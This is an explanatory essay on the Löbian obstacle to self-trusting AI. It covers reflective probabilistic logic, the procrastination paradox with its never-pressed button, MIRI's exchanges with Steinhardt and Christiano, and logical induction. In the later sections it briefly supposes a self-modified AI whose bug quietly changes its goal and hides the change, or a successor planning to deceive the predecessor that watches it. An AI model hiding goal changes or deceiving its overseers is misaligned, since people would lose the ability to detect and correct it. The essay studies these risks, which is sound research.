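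Maurmann's attempt to choose among the three values failed at a different point from Armstrong's proof. For any sentence θ, let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability above 0, then θ has probability 1".

1. Suppose that P(L) is above 0. Being above 0 is an open condition, so by the reflection principle P is certain that Pr('L') is above 0.
2. L and "Pr('L') is above 0" together imply "Pr('θ') is 1", so P gives this last sentence a positive probability.
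3. By the converse of the reflection principle, which covers closed intervals, P(θ) is 1.

So if L has a probability above 0, then θ has probability 1. This is exactly what L states, but P cannot assign L probability 1 on that basis, because L as a whole is not an open condition on probabilities and the reflection principle does not apply to it. If P(θ) is less than 1, P(L) has to be 0, even though what L states about P is correct. Maurmann tried replacing the strict inequalities with non-strict ones and adding small margins, but found that one step always needs an open condition where another needs a closed one.

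Maurmann called the converse used in the third step an "anti-Löb" principle. It is a real form of self-trust, but it concerns P's judgements about its own probabilities, whereas an agent considering a successor needs to trust judgements about the world.

### Can P be confident of its own principle?

The 2013 logic does much worse with general claims about its own reliability. The calculation with the sentence H ("P gives H a probability less than 1") has already shown that P gives probability 0 to the reflection principle written as a single sentence. That calculation assumed that Pr gives equivalent sentences the same probability, which is part of coherence. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* therefore combines the two claims, stating that no coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives positive probability to "Pr is coherent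 and obeys the reflection principle". An earlier proof had shown only that P could not both satisfy the principle and be certain of it.

The post grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on a logic that could reason about itself indirectly. They hoped that P would assign its own reflection principle some positive probability, however small. They could then condition on the principle to get a new assignment that was certain of it, and repeat the process to gain more reflective power each time. The stronger result ruled out this plan because conditioning on a sentence requires dividing by its probability, and P assigns the principle probability 0.

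An assignment can give the reflection principle probability 1 without obeying it. One example over Peano arithmetic starts with a P that satisfies the 2013 theorem and a model in which Pr stands for that P. The new assignment puts all its weight on this model. It gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr is coherent and reflective, because that statement is true in the model. But it gives every sentence either 0 or 1, so the value it implies for its own probability of the liar sentence is wrong.

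Commenters on the post asked whether a principle with a margin of error would do better. The 2013 logic already supplied one for individual sentences, as with Armstrong's second rule. The commenters wanted P to give probability 1 to a single statement covering all sentences with the same small margin. One commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof that this was impossible if the margin was small enough, but did not remember how it worked. A reply sketched the difficulty. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, some functions take nearby points to nearby points yet move every point by at least a fixed distance. One could probably use such a function to build a family of liar sentences that even approximate self-knowledge could not satisfy. The reply added that this argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. Someone else suggested letting the margin vary from sentence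 to sentence, but nobody had a good rule for setting it.

The assignment in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which satisfies the reflection principle for its own defining formula, has the same limitation. It cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflectivity, and the base theory can prove very little about it, which, the post concedes, weakens its main potential use in agents. A commenter was not troubled by the second point, because an agent can observe its own behavior and condition on what it sees if the assignment has no firmly held false beliefs about itself. The commenter thought the key next step, "that may or may not be possible", was to find an assignment that satisfies some reflection principle and gives that principle positive probability.

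The most promising suggestion was to reflect on expectations instead of probabilities. The liar sentence causes trouble because it changes abruptly from true to false as its probability crosses 0.5. A quantity defined as 1 minus the agent's own expectation of that quantity changes gradually, so the agent can expect exactly 0.5 and be right. The commenter proposed requiring that an agent's expectation of such a quantity equal its expectation of that same expectation, and thought this could become a basis for self-trust. A follow-up post of December 2015 claimed to have found distributions that are reflective about expectations and encode the fact that they are.

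### What logicians are willing to give up

A similar conflict between two rules arises in the theory of truth. Factivity is the rule that if φ is true, then φ. Necessitation is the rule that if the theory proves φ, it also proves that φ is true. Together they are inconsistent, because Factivity is enough to prove the liar sentence "this sentence is not true", and Necessitation then gives the contradictory result that the sentence is true. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* explains that one well-known theory of truth, FS, rejects Factivity, and another, KF, rejects Necessitation.

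If "is true" becomes "has probability 1", Factivity is clearly the rule to give up, because a reasonable person can be certain of something false. Necessitation has much more support, since Kolmogorov's standard axioms of probability give necessary truths probability 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* gives a reason for being "at the same time worried and cautiously hopeful" about a theory in which sentences can refer to their own probabilities.

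The 2013 logic makes the same choice. P gives probability 1 to whatever T proves, but also to H, which is false. This may be a small loss for a theory of rational belief, but it is a large one for the agent in the Löbian obstacle, which wanted Factivity so that it could conclude that an action is good from a successor's certainty that it is.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore explains why she instead writes the introspection rule with a truth predicate. She follows Stern, who had argued that principles about necessity should leave quoting sentences and removing the quotation marks to such a predicate. Under her rule, if it is true that φ has probability at least α, then the statement that this is true has probability 1. For ordinary sentences, this is the exact rule that Christiano and his co-authors had to give up in 2013. For paradoxical sentences, it depends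 on a theory of truth like the philosopher Saul Kripke's, in which some sentences are neither true nor false, and Christiano and his co-authors had objected to such gaps.

Her framework also lets agents have imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single values. This makes it easier to extend the framework to sentences about the agents' own probabilities. She also developed an alternative that keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but requires an infinite sequence of interpretations of the language. Christiano's approach seems simpler for an agent that has to act, because it always provides one number for each sentence. The procrastination paradox is an example of how acting on that number can go wrong.

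### The button, day by day

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed on some day, no matter which. Each day it reasons in a theory T. If T proves that the button will be pressed on a later day, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it presses the button. Suppose too that the agent trusts itself completely, so T includes the claim that whatever T proves is true.

On day 1, the agent thinks about what it will do on day 2. If it presses the button that day, the button is pressed after day 1. If it does not, T must have proved that the button will be pressed after day 2, and since T's theorems are true, it will be. Either way, the button is pressed after day 1. Having proved this, the agent does not press the button on day 1.

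On day 2, it reasons in the same way about day 3 and again does nothing. This repeats every day, so the agent never presses the button, although it always has a proof that it will. The agent can complete the proof without identifying the day, because it only needs to know that a later self will either press the button or have a good reason not to.

If T is ordinary ZFC, with no axiom asserting its own soundness, the agent presses the button on day 1. It would wait only if it could prove in T that a later self will press, which requires proving that on some later day the agent fails to find a proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

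One way to try to avoid this is to give each day's agent a different theory, so that T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, T₂ proves that T₃ is sound, and so on without end. No theory then proves its own soundness, and unlike the ladder described earlier, the sequence never runs out. But if such a sequence of theories extending Peano arithmetic exists, all of its theories have only non-standard models. Yudkowsky wrote up this result at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, crediting Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, and called it the Procrastination Theorem.

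The button example shows why, if the agent on each day uses that day's theory. T₁ proves that the button will be pressed after day 1, by the argument above with T₂'s soundness in place of T's. T₂ proves that it will be pressed after day 2, and so on. The agent never presses it, so each theory proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers. The theories may still be consistent, because they can have models with additional "days" that come after every day one could count to. In these models, the button is pressed on one of the additional days.

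### The same failure with probabilities

The 2013 logic already relied on non-standard models to handle the liar sentence. In 2014 Fallenstein examined how it handles the button in a short technical report, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI mentioned the report in *New paper* (2014), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper on self-reference. That paper had introduced the button as one of two opposite failures.

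The failure takes a few lines to derive. Let Eₙ be the sentence "someone presses the button after day n". The agent presses the button on day n if Pr('Eₙ') is less than 0.99, and otherwise waits. Suppose P(Eₙ) is less than 0.99 on some day n.

1. Anyone who presses the button after day n + 1 also presses it after day n, so P(Eₙ₊₁) is less than 0.99 too.
2. By the reflection principle, P is certain that Pr('Eₙ₊₁') is less than 0.99.
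3. By the agent's rule, P is then certain that the agent presses the button on day n + 1.
4. So P(Eₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

P(Eₙ) is therefore at least 0.99 for every n. The agent waits every day, always at least 99 per cent confident that a later self will press the button. Raising the threshold to 0.999999 makes no difference. A more cautious version of self-trust would not help either, because the argument uses only the reflection principle and the laws of probability. It does not require P to be confident of its own coherence or its own reflection principle.

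P is consistent, because it can put the weight for these predictions on models with additional days. An infinitesimal error in Pr was harmless when it affected only which side of 0.5 a probability fell on. Here the errors add up to a confident, false belief about whether the agent will ever do the one thing it cares about. The agent fails completely even though its beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate to within any margin above zero.

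*Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* found a closely related failure in a system derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in a sequence uses the oracle to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose the oracle gave less than probability 1 to "agent 5 or a later agent presses the button". It would then have to give less than probability 1 to "agent 6 or a later agent presses the button". Agent 5 would therefore get a higher expected payoff by pressing, so it would press. The first statement would then have probability 1, which contradicts the assumption.

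So, for every agent, the oracle has to assign probability 1 to that agent or a later one pressing the button. Each agent then expects the same payoff from pressing as from waiting, and nothing determines which it will choose. The oracle can consistently predict that each individual agent will wait and that the button will nevertheless be pressed. The agent doesn't have to wait, as it does in the version with the 0.99 threshold, but it can, so the button may still never be pressed.

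### Ways to get the button pressed

The agent is indifferent to delay, and small changes to its goal remove the problem. Suppose that each day's delay reduces the value of pressing by 1 per cent. Waiting is then worth at most 99 per cent of pressing today, even if the agent is sure that a later self will press, so it presses on day 1. Another proposal, from an online discussion, was to have agents expect their successors to choose imperfectly, with better actions more likely but never certain. There would then always be some chance that a later self fails to press, so pressing now would be worthwhile, depending on how much the agent values a later press.

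These changes solve the problem for a button, but some goals do not lose value with time. A participant in another discussion asked whether a wonderful human civilization that lasted some finite number of years and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. An agent that discounts the future enough to press the button promptly would have to say yes.

Other researchers limited the trust instead of changing the goal. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* compares several constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work. In one of them, Marcello's Waterfall, each agent trusts its future self, which overcomes the Löbian obstacle but also makes the agent procrastinate forever. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this, as does a construction called model polymorphism, or parametric polymorphism. Model polymorphism relies on a parent and its successor making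 their proofs at different times, so that the parent can trust its successor without also trusting the proof it is still making. In the discussion of MIRI's 2015 report, a reply described this as only a partial solution with a number of limitations.

A commenter on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* suggested weakening the 2013 logic's reflection principle until it could no longer establish that the button would probably be pressed. This would block the second step of the derivation above, but it would also leave the agent knowing less about itself. The replies show how hard it was to find a principle weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to be useful.

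In any sequence of agents that trust each other completely, each can rely on the next to press the button. If the agents do press it, something has limited their trust. Solving the Löbian obstacle requires an amount of trust that permits safe rewrites but not endless delay.

### What MIRI concluded in 2014 and 2015

Fallenstein and Soares argued that the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox were relevant beyond their formal model, but they offered only partial solutions.

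By the end of 2014, MIRI had answered the question Yudkowsky left open. Soares and Fallenstein considered the objection that the Löbian obstacle might be an artifact of formal logic, since a practical agent would use uncertain reasoning to assess a smarter successor. They replied that many Gödelian obstacles "carry over into early probabilistic logics in a straightforward way", citing Fallenstein's report. They still listed the obstacle as an open problem in their research agenda, asking how agents could gain very high confidence in agents with similar reasoning systems while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference.

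The claim about "many" obstacles is fair if it refers to the button and to P's inability to be confident of its own reflection principle. It does not apply to Löb's theorem, whose direct counterpart Armstrong had refuted. An agent using the 2013 logic can trust its own probabilities for a single sentence to any chosen level short of certainty, which a proof-based agent cannot do. But the 2013 logic still allows the harm that follows when an agent turns this trust into a rule for action.

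Soares and Fallenstein did not take this as a reason to abandon probabilities. They thought studying self-trust could show what kind of logically uncertain reasoning an agent needs, and they pointed to recent work that had moved the models from formal logic towards probabilistic settings. But proofs were still the main object of study. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares again concentrated on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on proofs, but considered formal proof the best model of abstract reasoning then available. They could not use standard expected utility theory because its agents work out the consequences of every available action, which violates the Vingean principle.

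## The objection that the obstacle did not need solving

Some critics accepted the mathematics of the 2013 result but thought that MIRI was working on the wrong question. They doubted that a real AI would ever face the Löbian obstacle, since people plan their own futures without facing it. If they were right, the failures of the 2013 logic, including the button that nobody presses, would matter little in practice.

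Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, started an early argument about this with *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He asked why people discover some ideas so long after they have everything they need to find them. One of his examples was the 2013 result, which built on ideas from the 1940s. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, replied in the comments that research is not so inefficient, because others had already explored almost all of his own promising ideas. He called the 2013 result interesting but thought MIRI had "oversold" it.

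### People and programs that seem to manage

Steinhardt argued that people predict their own behavior fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different. He also noted that researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about what programs will do, although the task is undecidable in theory, meaning that no single method gives the right answer for every program. He said that these theoretical limits rarely matter in practice, and that MIRI should explain why they would matter for a human-level AI.

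Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of the result. But he thought Steinhardt was missing the point, because no known formal framework could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people do reason this way, nobody fully understands how they do it. Christiano was happy for an agent to reach justified beliefs in any way it could, including by generalizing from experience rather than by proof. He described his own work as "plausibly but not obviously" a significant contribution.

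Steinhardt replied that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorems that they are an odd place to start, and that he was not dismissing a problem just because people can solve it. Another participant added that evolution, a fairly simple search that uses no deep mathematics, had produced creatures able to change themselves, and that AI developers might do the same.

The second example is weaker. A specialist in programming languages objected that undecidability is common in that field. Researchers deal with it by designing languages in which the undecidable cases cannot arise. An AI's designers could perhaps do the same, but Fallenstein pointed out that the Löbian obstacle is a different problem. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still analyze many useful programs. The obstacle concerns one particular program, a copy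 of the agent, which the agent fails to approve even though the copy is safe. Excluding awkward programs does not help with that unless the designers also restrict the agent to a logic too weak for Löb's theorem to apply.

One commenter took specialists' indifference as evidence that MIRI had overrated its insight. Someone replying from MIRI's side conceded that MIRI had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference. They also did not expect much interest, because they thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. Few specialists had a reason to look at the obstacle, so their indifference is weak evidence.

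### The emulated brain

Fallenstein tried to locate the disagreement with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent without changing its values. The emulation makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values (or stop working), or to realize that ordinary reasoning could not give it enough confidence and so make far fewer changes. The only way she knew for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs.

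She had given the numbers behind this in an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Keeping the risk of failure in each rewrite below one in 100 billion would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success over billions of rewrites. A looser limit could also be enough, but the risk must still be extremely low. Large experiments cannot establish such a low risk, because nobody can simulate beforehand what a rewrite will lead to after the AI has become superintelligent and spread beyond the solar system.

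She expected a real AI to prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer, not that its actions lead to good outcomes. It would use probabilities for everything else, including the chance that a cosmic ray upsets the hardware. It could also rely on methods that only tend to work when it can recover from a mistake, as in image processing, but it should not do so in the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the same goals.

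Steinhardt had suggested another way to control long-term risk, using a martingale. Fallenstein worked out what he might mean. Let q be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the AI's state is, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers.

1. Suppose that the AI accepts a rewrite only if it expects q to be at least as high afterwards as before.
2. Then the expected value of q at any later time is at least its value now.
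3. Since q is never above 1, its expected value is never more than the probability that q is above 0.
4. So the probability of avoiding catastrophe up to any later time is at least the present value of q.

If q is 0.99 now, the AI has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many rewrites it makes. A rewrite can carry some risk, as long as the chance of improvement offsets it.

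Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it does not explain how to find such a q or how the AI could know what to expect of it. Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful because it suggests accepting a risk only if the AI expects to learn something that will lower later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. Tests support a guarantee only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a self-improving AI keeps moving into new situations.

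Someone else noted that the total risk stays small if the risk of each rewrite shrinks quickly enough. If the first rewrite has a risk of 1 in 100, the next 1 in 1,000, the next 1 in 10,000 and so on, the total is about 1.1 per cent. Someone questioned in reply why the risks would fall this way, and Fallenstein's example suggests that they might not, since later rewrites take the AI further from anything it has tested.

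### Choosing changes that are easy to verify

Steinhardt also proposed a concrete rule for a program that chooses actions, keeps a running score of its utility, and can replace its method of choosing. The program should accept a new method only if, from some point on, the new method would always give a higher score than the old one. There may be no way to check this for every possible replacement, but the program can pick one that is easy to check.

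For example, the AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The diagram contains every possible sequence of events and perhaps some impossible ones. If no path through it leads to a bad group, nothing bad can happen, and a computer can check the whole diagram because it is finite. Steinhardt admitted that an AI limited to changes of this kind might seem severely hampered, but said that similar methods had worked very well on fairly complex systems. He also suggested a more general alternative, requiring a proof that each proposed change is safe.

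Fallenstein answered that this last suggestion was the "obvious" strategy from which MIRI had started. Steinhardt trusted his AI because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, but Löb's theorem prevents the AI from trusting its successor on those grounds. The problem is this lack of trust, rather than the rejection of some safe changes that have no proof. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a sequence of a million AIs, each of which builds the next. The people who build the first cannot understand the design of the last, so they have to reason that it will be safe because each AI builds only safe ones. The first AI has to be able to reason in the same way.

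The diagram method runs into this too. If the successor can rewrite itself, the diagram has to include the programs it might become. The AI could list these programs in advance, but then it has already checked every descendant, contrary to the Vingean principle. Or it could put all unknown future programs into one group, but then the diagram has to allow for any behavior, and the check fails. So the method works for an AI that chooses its changes from a known list, which might be enough for a long time, but it does not cover an AI that redesigns itself in unforeseen ways.

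Another way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to give the AI a component it cannot change. Fallenstein later gave the example of Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can replace its checker with one that accepts proofs in a more powerful language, after proving that the new checker accepts only theorems that the old one would have accepted. Users can repeat this without meeting the obstacle, because a protected part of the program makes the switch and nobody has to prove anything about that part. Fallenstein thought that a protected part like this could probably make it safe for an AI to help programmers with low-level work. She thought it very problematic for an AI acting in the world, because it ties the AI to one architecture and assumes a clean boundary between the AI and its surroundings.

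Fallenstein guessed that Steinhardt took human reasoning as a sign that some other kind of reasoning exists, closer to human thought than to logic, that is safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought it possible but unlikely that such reasoning exists, and asked how anyone would find it unless most kinds of reasoning were easy to make safe. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had offered no concrete examples, and that its arguments looked "really fishy" when one tried to supply them. Fallenstein replied that her examples were formal toy models, and that she could not describe a real self-rewriting AI in detail because nobody could yet describe any general AI in detail.

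In another discussion, Steinhardt said he expected researchers to solve most of these problems as a side effect of more fundamental work on AI. He added that he was not very confident of this and thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach.

### A successor's value as one more estimate

Christiano had defended the research topic against Steinhardt but later criticized MIRI's reasons for it. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that a good reasoner would handle self-modification as an ordinary case of deciding under logical uncertainty.

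Suppose agent A shares human values, represented by the utility function U, and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as people do. A is considering whether to build agent B.

1. What matters to A is how high U will be if B exists.
2. This is one more quantity to estimate, like tomorrow's temperature or the number of primes below a trillion.
3. If A estimates as well as people do, it will not predictably set the value too high or too low.
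4. If B also maximizes U, A should understand that B's existence will tend to be good.
5. So A will give B's existence the right weight when it decides.

A can approve B without a general assurance that B's conclusions are true, even if it thinks B will sometimes be wrong. A does not infer "it is true" from "B has proved it", so Löb's theorem does not apply.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about A, as Christiano acknowledges when he writes that the problem would be solved if such a reasoner existed. The 2013 logic does not provide one, because no computer can calculate its probabilities and it sometimes assigns probability 1 to false statements. He concludes that researchers will either have to solve whatever is left of the problem anyway to build human-level AI, or can leave it to a human-level AI.

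The assumption of good calibration is also a strong one. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the things it considers 90 per cent likely turn out to be true. People can check this for a weather forecaster, who makes many similar forecasts and soon learns the results. An agent deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor makes a few very unusual forecasts, and a mistake could be impossible to correct. Good calibration on questions that people can test is only limited evidence of good calibration on these forecasts.

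An agent that compares a thousand designs and builds the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick a design it has overrated, even if its estimates are right on average across all the designs. Christiano's A would allow for this, since otherwise it would predictably overestimate the design it chose. But its calibration then has to hold for the chosen designs as well, which is much harder to check.

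The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that bears on Christiano's assumption. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she explains that the theory addresses non-realizability, in which a learner cannot assume that its real environment is among the hypotheses it is considering. An agent with a more intelligent successor is plausibly in this situation, because it cannot run an exact model of something that thinks better than it does. The usual reasons for expecting a learner's estimates to become accurate then no longer apply. A theory of such learners might replace part of the assumption with a theorem, but it would still have to be extended from learning about an environment to deciding which successor to build.

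### Tens of changes instead of billions

Christiano then considers the objection that self-modification requires extraordinary confidence. Part of his answer is that ten successive improvements of 30 per cent each would make an AI about 13.8 times as efficient. Once AI does most of the work of designing AI, a gain like this makes the earlier work obsolete, so the original designers only have to worry about the first few changes. He concludes that one should talk about "tens" of changes at most, and that "billions" is misleading.

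Each change can be much less reliable if an agent makes only twenty of them rather than a thousand. If the risk of each change is below 1 in 2,000, the chance that all twenty go well is at least 99 per cent. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per rewrite, which is dangerous over a thousand rewrites, adds up to only about 2 per cent over twenty.

A defender of the larger number might say that each 30 per cent improvement consists of many small changes, any of which could go wrong. Christiano replies that large software updates also consist of many small changes, and that their failures are strongly correlated, so the risk of the whole update can be far smaller than the sum of the risks of each change. The AI can also save up small changes and install them together without losing much speed. If it waits for a 30 per cent improvement, it works at no less than 1/1.3 of the speed it could have had, a loss of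 at most about 23 per cent.

Batching also gives the old version time to examine the new one. Christiano expects earlier versions to watch their successors, and he thinks the most worrying bugs are rare. Such a bug would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal and making it hide the change. He thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several different supervision systems fail at once.

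The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that each of the ten changes is easy to judge. If a billion changes together gave the same factor of 13.8, each would improve efficiency by less than three parts in a billion, and an AI could compare the versions before and after each change almost line by line. Each of ten large changes would be harder to inspect. The argument also assumes that supervision is independent of the system it supervises. If the old and new versions share a mistaken idea of good reasoning, the old one will not recognize the resulting mistakes.

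Christiano discusses a related worry, that an AI that rejects a valid way of reasoning will design successors that also reject it, making the error permanent. He is skeptical, because an AI trying to predict well will come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions. He thinks people learned the rules of logic in much the same way. This is plausible for patterns that affect predictions the AI can check, but less so for patterns that matter only in situations it has not yet encountered.

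### Self-trust that evidence can overturn

Christiano's essay also gives a different account of self-trust. MIRI's early models treated trust as a general rule that whatever the successor proves is true. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats those of wise colleagues, as evidence that may be strong but that further information can overturn. He says people have no axiom of self-trust and trust themselves to the extent that they have seen themselves to be trustworthy.

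He illustrates this with the probabilistic liar sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose he learns that he assigns X a probability of 49 per cent. Then X is true, so he changes his mind and believes it. If self-trust meant keeping whatever probability he found himself to have, he would have to stay at 49 per cent while knowing that X was true. He compares this to learning that he assigns some ordinary sentence Y a probability of 49 per cent and that Y is true. There too, he would start to believe Y.

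The example is clearest if X is about his probability at a particular moment, say noon. At one minute past noon, he learns that his probability at noon was 49 per cent, concludes that X is true, and can keep believing it. If X is about his current probability, believing it makes it false. When he notices that he believes it, he has to change his mind again, and he may never settle. The 2013 logic deals with this second, undated kind of sentence. Christiano's approach gives the agent a good way to treat its past judgments but does not determine what probability it should assign to the undated sentence.

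Christiano's idea seems to help with the button. On day 1,000, an agent whose self-trust rests on experience could notice that its 999 earlier selves had each relied on a later one to press it, and that none had. The agent might then press the button itself. But this record does not prove that no later self will ever press it, and Christiano offers no theorem that such an agent would stop waiting.

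He acknowledges that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, what this knowledge consists of, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He thinks these questions call for different techniques from MIRI's, and that a method for "licensing" a successor, which gives an agent permission to build it, is not promising unless it also improves the agent's predictions.

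### Whether tests can show that a reasoner is good

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein replied to a post in which Christiano made the same case, and she changed her mind about part of it. She accepts that there may be a route that avoids billions of verified rewrites. People would build an agent as good as they are at mathematical philosophy, meaning questions such as which axioms to accept. The agent would improve itself ten or twenty times, by about 30 per cent each time, making it about 13 or 190 times as capable. It would then design a way of making decisions that is reliable enough for an intelligence explosion.

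She agreed that this had a good chance of working under two conditions. The first agent had to share human values and reason as well as people do. It also had to have a clean design that its makers understood, so that an older version watching a newer one would notice a thought like "let's deceive my predecessor". Christiano had not mentioned the second condition.

Her remaining doubt was whether anyone could know that the first condition held. Formal proofs can give people high confidence that a system will reason correctly even in cases they have not tested. But no proof can do this for mathematical philosophy, because it includes deciding what to accept as a proof. Fallenstein had earlier expected an AI to use less certain reasoning for most purposes and something very like proof for anything that would be catastrophic to get wrong. For example, an AI writing database software might use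 hunches to choose an algorithm but would verify that the finished program works correctly.

Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky was initially worried mainly about whether an agent would start with the right goals, and less about the quality of its reasoning. If an agent proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians spent a month confirming that they were correct and insightful, Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion that began with this agent to preserve its goals, whether or not they were good.

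Fallenstein thought that testing an agent on theorems would not cover everything it has to do. For instance, it might discover that its basic picture of the world is wrong and have to decide what its goals mean in the new one, or it might have to stop treating itself as separate from its environment. An agent could be excellent at theorems and fail badly at either. It might also have a bad philosophical idea so rarely that no test would reveal it, or only when a more intelligent successor suggested it.

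One could object that people might fail in the same strange situations. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is much better than human engineers at making robust systems. For example, animals live in cities, and trees survive holes in their trunks. People usually do something reasonable in new surroundings too, but that may be because of how they evolved, and other intelligent systems may not share the ability. This also answers Steinhardt's original point. Human reasoning shows that a mind can manage without Löb's theorem, but it is weaker evidence that an engineered mind would.

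In the comments, a critic agreed with Yudkowsky that the goals were the main difficulty but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help with them. The critic saw no special role for proofs and thought reasoning well in new situations was part of making good predictions, which ordinary methods could ensure. Fallenstein planned to study a wider range of models of self-improvement and to look harder for logical methods that might apply to an artificial philosopher. She also continued to think about using something like formal proofs for critical tasks.

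### A belief kept outside the logic

A later post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, gives another reason to think the obstacle is not real. It accepts Löb's theorem but denies that the theorem matters to an agent. A logic consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. To use it, an agent also needs an interpretation that connects the symbols to things in the world. Soundness depends on this interpretation, so manipulating symbols cannot establish it. For example, a chess program that does not know about castling will draw false conclusions about some games even if its logic is perfect.

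The author concludes that an agent holds its belief in the soundness of its logic outside that logic. The agent believes that what it proves is true, because otherwise it would have no reason to act on its proofs. It can therefore accept a successor's proof for the same reason it accepts its own. The belief begins as an uncertain hypothesis, and the agent revises it when a conclusion turns out to be false.

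A critic in the comments asked how such an agent would make decisions. If its original logic is L, adding the belief that L is sound gives a stronger logic, which puts the agent back in the hierarchy of theories. The agent can trust a successor that uses L, but not a copy of itself that also acts on the added belief.

The author replied that both agents may hold the extra belief but should accept only proofs in L. The critic thought this restated the obstacle, since an agent could then endorse only reasoning weaker than its own. If only the successor is restricted to proofs in L, it is less capable than its maker, as though the maker had given it "a frontal lobotomy". If the maker is restricted too, it meets the original obstacle and cannot decide to build the successor.

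The two also disagreed about what trust is. The author thought any definition under which an agent does not trust itself is clearly a bad one. The author argued that trust should mean accepting what another agent proves, and that whether that agent then acts as promised is a separate problem. The critic took trust to mean relying on another agent for important tasks, as a self-modifying AI must. The author's proposal does not help with trust in this sense, because the agent's rule for deciding whether to build something does not use its belief in soundness.

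The suggestion that agents should test their soundness by experience is more convincing, and it is close to Christiano's view of self-trust. But it also lacks a rule for turning the results of such tests into a decision about a successor that has not yet acted.

The critic later took back part of the objection. They thought they had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had said only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle. They still did not understand the author's approach and asked whether a more formal version existed.

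## What logical induction proves about trusting later beliefs

Christiano wanted an agent to trust its own judgment only as far as its record justifies, but he had no theorem about such an agent. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three other MIRI researchers designed a reasoner that comes close to his idea and proved a good deal about it. They wanted a way to be uncertain about facts that thinking alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Coherent probabilities, like those of the 2013 logic, don't allow this uncertainty.

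"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, while a slower theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory. Pₙ(φ) is the probability the reasoner gives to the sentence φ on day n.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

To judge whether these probabilities are reasonable, Garrabrant and colleagues treat them as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents on day n. A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. An efficient trader can compute its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n.

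The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the prices. On any day, a plausible world is a way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorem prover's output so far, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's cash and shares in each plausible world. A trader exploits the prices if, over all days and all plausible worlds, there is a limit to its net loss but not to its net gain.

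Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share every day. If the theorem prover proved it on day 10, the trader would have spent $5 on ten shares worth $10, and would gain another 50 cents every day after that. The trader would never have more than $5 at risk, so it would exploit the prices.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5. Once the theorem prover proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

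Orders must also vary continuously with prices. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" shows why. It is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a trader should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously makes no trade at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells. The rule limits traders' precision about prices, much as the open intervals of the 2013 principle limited P's precision about its own probabilities.

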